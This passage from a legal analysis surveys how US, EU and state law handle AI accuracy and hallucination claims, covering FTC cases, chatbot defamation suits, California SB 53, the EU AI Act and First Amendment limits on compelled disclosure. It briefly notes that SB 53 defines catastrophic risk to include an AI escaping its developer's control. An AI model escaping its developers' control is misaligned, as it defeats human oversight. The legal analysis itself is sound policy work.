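Finally, a seller has to make a claim before the FTC can ask for evidence. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided that a seller who stays silent is generally not deceiving anyone, although silence about a serious danger can still be "unfair". A provider that tells its customers only that its assistant "can make mistakes" has hardly made an accuracy claim, so the FTC can't ask it for evidence of accuracy.

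### Pieces and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarize hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), the Texas attorney general alleged that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The state considered these figures likely to be inaccurate and brought the matter under its consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

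A rate below 0.001% means fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 outputs, which is very hard to show. Even if a tester found none, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, because a product with a rate of exactly one in 100,000 would still pass the test about 5% of the time (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At one minute per summary, this would take a clinician 5,000 hours. The rate also depends on what the company counts as "severe", so a company could truthfully report a very low rate by counting only errors that would have killed someone.

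In September 2024, Pieces and the state settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise that Texas law lets the attorney general accept instead of suing. The assurance requires Pieces to:

- define any metric it uses to advertise its AI's output and explain how it calculated the figure, or else hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings
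- tell customers about the product's known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk that inaccurate output will injure a patient
- explain what the product is for, what kinds of data and models went into training it, and what training its users need
- give customers the documentation they need to notice patterns of inaccurate output

The first duty deals with the problem of competing error rates. The fictional provider could still advertise "wrong on only 18% of questions" under this duty, but it would have to say that the denominator includes declined questions. A lawyer could then work out that about 20% of the answers on the screen are wrong.

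Pieces paid no penalty, although the Texas act allows up to $10,000 per violation. No court decided whether its figures were false. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. Pieces also said the assurance lasts five years and that the company could ask to have it rescinded after one. That first year ended in September 2025, and neither side appears to have announced a change since.

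Under the Texas statute (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*), failure to comply with the assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, so the state would start with most of its case made. The statute also preserves individuals' right to sue, which the FTC Act never gave them.

### Workado and the 98% detector

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it when it made the claim, either of which would be enough to establish a violation.

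According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In testing, the tool was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance. A customer who checked 100 AI-written blog posts would have expected the tool to miss 2, but it would have missed about 47.

The case is useful for AI providers because the test did not match the task. Even a genuine score of 98% on student essays would not have supported a claim about blog posts. Similarly, a provider whose assistant answers bar exam questions well would need separate evidence to claim that it accurately answers the questions lawyers ask at work.

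The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness could matter a lot for AI, since a new release can make last year's test irrelevant. As the FTC proposed it, the order also requires Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within one day of making such a claim. Customers normally don't see an advertiser's evidence, so this requirement is closer to a disclosure rule than the ban is.

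The FTC approved the final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025, after receiving two public comments. The order runs for 20 years, and the FTC's case page lists no modifications. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against another AI company, Rytr, as part of the Trump administration's review of rules that might burden AI. Rytr's tool wrote product reviews, and the FTC had not accused the company of exaggerating the tool's accuracy. But the FTC has left the Workado order in place, which suggests that it still targets false performance claims even though it wants to regulate AI less.

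It is less clear what evidence would satisfy the FTC. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how a company tested and trained its model. Chatbots do not yet have an equivalent to the decades of cases that established what a good trial looks like for drugs and dietary supplements.

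Regulators acted against Pieces and Workado over the accuracy figures they advertised. A competitor with an equally unreliable product that advertised no figure would have faced less legal risk. Advertising law therefore gives companies a reason to say nothing about reliability, much as *Macquarie* does.

### When a warning protected the provider

Most of the recent court rulings on AI errors concern the AI's answers rather than the provider's advertising, and many of the plaintiffs are people an AI made false statements about. Providers in these cases tend to rely on their warnings, so the rulings are the best evidence of how much a warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects a provider in court.

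In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl suspected the accusation was false, confirmed that within about 90 minutes and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

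OpenAI told the court that it had displayed warnings below the text box and at login that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information, and that its terms of use required users to verify what they published. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT's responses to Riehl's request also included warnings that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

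Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact without checking it. Walters had argued against this reasoning before the ruling. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his comparison of OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says he doesn't know if a story is true and then tells it anyway. He objected that a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid liability.

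That objection is a good one, but the ruling doesn't establish that scattered general warnings are enough. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had received warnings about the document he was asking about. Like the warnings that protected Trump's casino prospectus, these addressed the specific statement in dispute. The court didn't need to decide what would have happened if Riehl had seen only the general warning. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) also notes that the court relied heavily on Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT and did not set a general test for what a reasonable AI user would believe.

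Walters also lost on fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability, making a provider liable for every error however careful it had been. That objection is a problem for the argument that a provider is responsible for misleading confidence whenever it knows some of its product's confident answers are wrong. But knowing that errors happen is different from knowing that they are far more common than the product's tone suggests. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful provider would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts industry-leading.

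The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the case was too weak to be very instructive, since Walters had admitted he suffered no damage. He also saw a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company that large more or less sets the practice itself. *Omnicare* has the same weakness where it lets industry custom shape what investors can expect.

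### When the company answered for its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the lower fare afterward. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the answer included a link to the airline's real policy, which did not allow this. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

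In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable to a customer, Moffatt, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that its chatbot gave a wrong answer because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on that answer. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

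Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission", as the Canadian law firm Lerners reports. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another.

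Of these cases, this is the closest to that of the lawyer who missed an appeal because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, since Moffatt relied on a chatbot's answer and lost money. But Air Canada wrote its own fare rules and could easily have checked the chatbot against them, while OpenAI can't check every answer about every court's deadlines. Air Canada also failed to give the tribunal the contract terms it wanted to rely on, whereas a chatbot provider would produce its terms of use. The decision also doesn't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools.

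*Moffatt* and *Walters* are easy to reconcile because Riehl doubted the answer he got and checked it, while Moffatt believed his and acted on it. It is harder to say how courts should treat the many users who have seen a warning and believe the answer anyway.

### Later rulings

Two rulings from 2026 make it harder for providers to rely on the possibility that users will check AI answers. The first concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026, they confused a Munich publishing house with other companies and described it as known for dubious business practices, including tricking people into subscriptions. On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted a temporary injunction and held Google directly liable because the summary was Google's own statement rather than just a list of other people's statements.

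Google argued that sensible users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement. It compared people who read only the summary to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, whom German courts already protect. The summary was complete in itself and didn't indicate that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to distrust it and open every link.

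This last argument applies to almost any AI assistant. A provider sells its product as a way to save time, but a user who checks every answer saves much less. A provider that tells customers they can rely on its product is therefore in an awkward position if it argues in court that nobody should rely on it.

The court might decide differently about a chatbot with a notice under every answer. According to the judgment, the overview had no disclaimer, although ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the court had found one insufficient. The publisher had also complained to Google before suing, and the court suggested that a duty to check might begin only with such a complaint. Google has said it will appeal. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, another German court took a different approach in a similar case, though both rulings suggest that a provider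 loses the special protection given to search engines once an answer counts as the provider's own statement.

The second ruling came from Delaware on July 24. Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault and a shooting, in 22 answers between August and October 2025. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its warnings meant no reasonable person would have believed the answers. The judge refused in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She could not tell how prominent the warning was, what it said, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had evidence on these points when it ruled.

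Starbuck also says he repeatedly told Google about the problem, including in two letters sent to its legal department before any of the 22 answers appeared. A general warning is a weaker defense for a company that knew its product was making a specific kind of false statement. The same reasoning applies in hypothetical-risk cases such as *Funko*.

A refusal to dismiss proves little, as one part of the ruling shows. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false stories about him to 2,843,917 users, a number he got from Google's AI. Google argued that he couldn't claim the product's output was habitually false and then rely on that output. The judge let the allegation stand for now because, at this stage, she had to accept any claim that could possibly be true.

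If the case continues, the parties may have to produce evidence about who saw the notice and whether it affected them. This evidence would be valuable because judges have so far mostly guessed how warnings work. Cason assumed that a warned user would check, but the experiments on notices and checking give little reason to expect this.

In another pending case, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that customers canceled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company wants more than $100 million from Google. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

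### California's rule on misleading statements

Courts deal with errors case by case after harm has occurred, but a few newer statutes regulate what AI developers say before any harm occurs. Of these, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, borrows most visibly from securities law. It bans developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are also banned from misleading the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

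SB 53 makes an exception for a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and its executives sincerely believe this but never had the model tested. They acted in good faith, but a court could well find the statement unreasonable. The company would then be liable, whereas investors suing over a similar statement under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove at least recklessness.

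| | Rule 10b-5 | FTC Act, Section 5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anything material to buying or selling a security | Any claim that matters to customers | Catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their safety frameworks |
| State of mind | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Irrelevant | An honest and reasonable statement is exempt |
| Who can sue | Investors and the SEC | The FTC | California's attorney general |
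| Typical sanction | Damages or penalties | An order, with penalties for breaking it | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

SB 53's exception is closer to the older SEC rule on projections, with its reasonable-basis test, than to the 1995 safe harbor. Attaching warnings to a claim does not protect a developer that had no grounds for making it.

However, SB 53 does almost nothing about everyday errors. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few routes, such as weapons, major crimes committed by an AI, or an AI escaping its developer's control. A legal assistant that invented precedents for years could cost its users $1 billion in total and still fall far outside this definition. When developers release a new model, they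 must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses, but they don't have to report how often it is wrong.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar in this respect. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send regulators confidential summaries of catastrophic risks, usually every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements in what they send. None of these rules requires developers to disclose an error rate for ordinary use.

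### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy figures only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the accuracy users can expect, based on testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

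If the fictional assistant fell under these articles, its provider would have to state the assistant's measured accuracy and disclose that errors are more common on state procedure. This disclosure is very close to a meaningful cautionary statement in securities law, but it must include a number, and the provider can't avoid it by staying silent.

Whether a legal research assistant falls under the EU AI Act's accuracy rules depends on who uses it. The Act classes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but not AI that helps law firms do the same. The provider could therefore have to give an accuracy figure to a court in Lyon but not to the lawyers who argue there. General chatbots aren't high-risk by default either, even though people ask them about medicine and law every day.

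The Act also leaves the choice of metric to the provider. The fictional assistant's provider could report an error rate of 18%, 20% or 60%, as long as the instructions name the metric. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks, and the bodies that write European technical standards are working on more detailed requirements. Until they finish, buyers may find it hard to compare two products. The Act doesn't set a minimum score either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which a provider can interpret generously.

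The instructions go to the organization that uses the system rather than the people it affects, so a bank would learn how often its credit model is wrong, but a rejected applicant might not. But providers must upload the instructions for most stand-alone high-risk systems to a public EU database, where a determined applicant could look them up.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to give companies more time. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. It is therefore too early to know whether providers will publish useful figures or make them hard to find in a long manual.

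### Filings as evidence against marketing

A filing can help customers even if few of them read it, because lawyers and regulators can compare it with the company's advertising. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, warn that each new report required by an AI law creates a record that a court can compare with what the company told customers and investors.

The main example is an October 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which one of Cruise's self-driving cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and didn't mention the dragging. But it also had to report the accident to federal and state regulators, and the full story came out after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. When investors sued, the judge compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the differences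 enough to support allegations of falsity and scienter.

The same comparison could work for accuracy. Suppose the fictional provider sells its assistant to courts in France as well as to law firms in Texas. It gives an error rate of 18% in its European instructions but promises less than 5% on its American website. The Texas firm, or the state's attorney general, would no longer need to test the product or persuade a judge to open the provider's files, because the provider's own instructions would contain the contradicting figure. Scienter would also be much easier to prove, since the provider could hardly deny knowing a figure it had published.

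The provider could argue in its defense that the 18% came from an older version, from questions about French law, or from a test that counted errors differently. These are fair points if true, which is why a filing needs to state the version, the tasks and the metric. Pao and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which the filing is narrow and the marketing is broad. A company might report an incident procedure that covers one family of models, then tell investors it has one for everything built on its technology.

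Plaintiffs will get some records only through a lawsuit. Connecticut's new AI law, for instance, requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risks. These summaries won't be public, but if a catastrophe happened after executives had described the risk as small, the summaries they had received would be good evidence of what they knew. California's training data law, which xAI is challenging in court, creates a public record that plaintiffs could use in a similar way.

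Pao and colleagues advise companies facing this risk to document the factual basis for every AI claim before making it, which the substantiation rule already more or less requires. They also advise searching public statements for words like "all" and "fully", and using plain language instead of technical terms. Documenting the basis for claims will lead companies to test more, but companies that only edit their wording will just write vaguer advertisements. They could safely advertise "the most trustworthy assistant" regardless of what the filing contains.

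The US does not yet have much of a record of everyday errors to compare. Developers can meet New York's requirement for a report on each new model by publishing a system card. They sometimes include hallucination tests in these cards, but no state requires them to. If a developer's hallucination results are quoted against it in court, it could leave such results out of its next system card.

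## Limits on what governments may require AI providers to say

Existing law mostly punishes providers for bad claims about reliability, so a provider with a poor error rate can protect itself by not publishing it. A legislature could close that gap by requiring providers to disclose their reliability. But the First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. The Trump administration has also been trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In November 2026, New York's governor vetoed a bill requiring only a one-line notice, partly on First Amendment grounds.

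### New York's one-line notice

In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York lawmakers. Two of them, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, responded with a bill on AI errors, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The final text of the bill, A3411B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025), would have required the "owner, licensee or operator" of any generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously" display a notice that the system's outputs "may be inaccurate".

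The bill didn't prescribe exact words, but it would have required every system to display the same generic warning, regardless of how often the system was wrong. ChatGPT already displays such a notice. Grok would have had to add one to the screen where users type, because Campbell found its warning in the terms of service instead.

A company that left out the notice would have faced a penalty of up to $1,000 "for each instance", with each uninformed user counting as a separate violation. Leaving it out for 10,000 users could therefore have cost $10 million. The bill's first draft set the penalty at $25,000 and also required a warning that outputs may be "inappropriate", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026).

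The Assembly passed the bill on January 28, 2026, and the Senate on March 9, with a nearly unanimous combined vote. Trade groups then spent the summer asking Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that the words "consistently" and "inappropriate" were too vague, although the legislature had already deleted both. Its better objections were that voice assistants have no screen to show a notice on and that "instance" could mean a session or a single prompt.

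The best criticism of the notice came from the American Fintech Council, a lobby for financial technology companies. In the council's *NY* (2026), Ashley Urisman wrote that the notice gives "little practical guidance regarding when caution is warranted". She expected most customers to stop noticing it, and the few who heeded it to distrust accurate information about their accounts. Judges have made a similar complaint about boilerplate in securities filings. However, the council wanted exemptions for its members' customer service tools and did not offer to publish anything more informative.

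Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20. She called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might raise "constitutional and pragmatic challenges", and objected that it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual. She was right about the coverage, because the definition included images, video and audio. A program that generates fantasy art would have had to warn that its images may be inaccurate. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her on the bill. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise with her in 2027.

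No court ever considered A3411B. Whether a narrower version would survive depends on which of several constitutional tests a judge applied to it.

### When a government can compel commercial speech

Courts review compelled speech by businesses under three main tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about what a company sells | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and no undue burden |
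| Intermediate scrutiny | Most other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, and rules that favor a viewpoint | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

A judge must first decide whether the speech is commercial. The core example is an advertisement that proposes a sale, but some courts include other information that helps people decide whether to make a transaction. If the speech is commercial, the judge considers whether the required disclosure is factual and uncontroversial enough to qualify for the test that is easiest for the government to pass.

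The test for required disclosures in advertising comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this, because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate facts about his own services. The required information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the requirement to disclose it must not be "unjustified or unduly burdensome".

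The disclosure in *Zauderer* corrected a half-truth in an advertisement, but some appeals courts have since applied the test to disclosures with other aims. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. CCIA told Hochul that courts accept mandatory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. *Berkeley* is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the notice described the guidelines accurately but nobody had proved that the phones were dangerous.

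The Supreme Court made the test harder to meet in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned someone else's services and a highly controversial subject. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no medical license, a fact about their own business, but the Court held that this rule would probably fail even under *Zauderer*. California had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion, and some advertisements would have needed the statement in as many as 13 languages.

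A law that requires a company to make a true statement about its own product can be unconstitutional if the government can't show a real problem that the requirement would address, or if the statement crowds out the company's message. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

These limits also apply to securities disclosure. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that couldn't rule this out had to state, in a report to the SEC and on its website, that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down the required statement by two votes to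 one.

The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also held that the required statement would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the SEC had no good evidence that it would help anyone in the Congo and because the phrase implied moral guilt. The SEC had argued that the phrase was factual because the law defined it, but the majority replied, in effect, that a government could then force a company to condemn itself in any terms the government chose to define. The decision left in place the duties to investigate and to file a report.

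This ruling doesn't threaten audited accounts or most of Form 10-K, which give investors financial information they need to value a company. The minerals rule, by contrast, had a humanitarian aim, and in an earlier opinion in the case the court refused to relax the test just because Congress had put that rule into securities law. A reliability mandate would likewise be no safer from constitutional challenge merely because a legislature assigned it to the SEC.

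### Climate reports

The Ninth Circuit has recently had to separate facts from opinions in two climate laws that California passed in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three kinds of greenhouse gas emissions:

- **Scope 1** comes from sources the company owns or controls.
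- **Scope 2** comes from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
- **Scope 3** comes from others in its value chain, such as suppliers and customers.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances. Business groups sued over both laws. At the January 2026 hearing, the judges explored the boundary between standardized data and narrative based on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026).

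On November 9, a divided panel upheld the refusal to block Scope 1 and 2 reporting but found Scope 3 reporting and all of SB 261 probably unconstitutional. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment decisions. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". The reporting requirements passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that such reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The panel did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

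The Scope 3 rule failed because it concerns third parties' conduct and is too weakly linked to investment decisions. SB 261 failed because it demands "subjective ideological assessments" and makes companies answer a speculative and contested policy question. The panel applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to the Scope 3 rule.

These are predictions about who will win, since the case has not gone to trial. A district judge must also decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, California could also lose the parts the panel approved.

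### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is closer to a reliability rule because it concerns AI products and the people who use them. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources and collection dates. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI during the case.

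On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. xAI argued that the law was an indirect attempt to influence the views its models express, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. He reasoned that someone might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data to judge whether it was "reliable for the consumer's purposes", and he saw nothing political in that. He treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models.

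Bernal's reasoning applies even better to error rates. A test result measures a model's accuracy on medical questions, which a patient could only guess at from a list of medical datasets. If the state may require the list as evidence of reliability, it is hard to see why it couldn't require the test result.

Bernal was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that stricter test, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that consumers get little use from the summaries, and satisfying their curiosity is generally not a strong enough reason to compel speech.

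xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague. Bernal was unconvinced, since the 12 topics explain what the summary must contain and xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. A law that required providers to disclose "reliability" with no further explanation would be more exposed to this objection.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny and also argues that the law destroys the value of its trade secrets. California's attorney general replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which often sides with speakers against governments, supported California here. In Knight Institute's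 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it calls for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

xAI renewed its request before the appeals court on November 18, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. The climate ruling probably helps California, because a developer's training data is part of its own operations. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that filed a brief on California's side, told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state. But a broad ruling for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer.

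### A generic notice

A state law requiring chatbots that answer factual questions to display the sentence "This system can make mistakes" would probably be constitutional. The sentence is short, politically neutral and true of every such product, and most large providers already display something like it. New York has a similar law that requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge found that law constitutional, and Troutman Pepper Locke reported in March that the ruling was on appeal.

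The best argument against the notice is that it doesn't work. Under *NIFLA*, a state must show a real problem that the disclosure would help solve, and under intermediate scrutiny the rule must directly advance the state's interest. Providers could cite the experiments in which such notices barely changed what people did, and point out that nearly everyone already believes the required statement.

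This argument is unlikely to succeed often, since courts applying *Zauderer* rarely demand experiments. But it creates a difficulty for states, because making a notice blander leaves less to dispute but also weakens the state's reason for requiring it.

### A measured error rate

A measured error rate is more useful, and a requirement to disclose it still has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Like Scope 1 emissions, it describes the company's own activity and helps people decide on a transaction. In some ways it is easier to defend than an emissions report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that *Zauderer* couldn't cover emissions reports because they don't concern a product or service on offer. An error rate does concern a product on offer, and the person reading it may be about to buy that product.

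Governments have long required products to carry measured figures, such as a car's fuel economy or the calories in packaged food. If the provider of the fictional legal assistant had to publish "18 wrong answers to 100 test questions" on its sales page, it would be in much the same position as a car maker that must publish fuel economy.

The provider's best reply is that AI errors, unlike fuel economy, have no official test. The same results gave the assistant an error rate of 18%, 20% or 60%, depending on the denominator. If a state required only the 60% figure, the provider would have to publish a number that many readers would misunderstand. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because California relied on one agency whose view most regulators did not share. A provider could similarly argue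 that a disputed benchmark isn't "uncontroversial".

This objection is serious for some error rates but not all. Experts may dispute which questions a test should contain, but they can agree that the assistant answered 18 of its 100 questions wrong. A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend if the state made the provider name the test and let it add an explanation. The state should also avoid questions without settled answers. Whether an appeal is due in 20 or 30 days is a matter of fact, but a law that counted answers about abortion or immigration as errors would invite strict scrutiny.

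The conflict-minerals ruling also gives states a reason to choose their terms carefully. "Hallucination rate" is a technical term with a formula, but most readers associate hallucination with mental illness. A provider could challenge the term by arguing that, like "conflict free", it is a loaded phrase with an official definition. The term "wrong answers" would be harder to challenge.

A state that required AI providers to disclose error rates would also have far less research to cite than California, which could cite studies of what happens when companies report emissions. The state could rely on its interest in informing buyers, since the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar interest in informing investors, but testing the disclosure before the law took effect would strengthen its case.

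### A company's own view of its risks

Requiring providers to assess their own risks would follow securities law most closely, since it has for decades made companies describe what could harm them. The argument for this requirement is that the provider knows more than any regulator about where its product fails. The government would not dictate the conclusions or the wording, so the provider could write what it believes. A lawyer also couldn't learn from a number alone that the assistant struggles with state procedure.

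SB 261 also let companies write their own reports, but the Ninth Circuit found it probably unconstitutional. The court had reached a similar result in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), over a law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Requiring a company to take a position on a contested subject can compel speech even if the company chooses the position.

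How much of securities disclosure law carries over to AI depends on which risks the provider has to assess. A provider required to describe the tasks on which its tests found the most errors would be reporting facts, though choosing what to include takes some judgment. If it had to assess the danger its product poses to society, it would be giving an opinion on a question that divides the industry. Anthropic and its critics disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a developer that considers the idea absurd could reasonably object to writing a report on it.

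The ruling on SB 261 also raises a question about the SEC's risk factor rule, which requires judgments about the future too. The likely distinction is that the SEC rule applies to companies that want money from the public, as part of a system for protecting investors, whereas SB 261 applied to companies because of their size, including private ones. If courts accept that distinction, a state would have more trouble requiring risk assessments from every large AI provider than the SEC has requiring them from Anthropic. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, would then be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a law on error rates, though their narrower definitions of risk should make them easier to defend.

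### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, even a state law that satisfies the First Amendment. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, including laws that might compel unconstitutional disclosures. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

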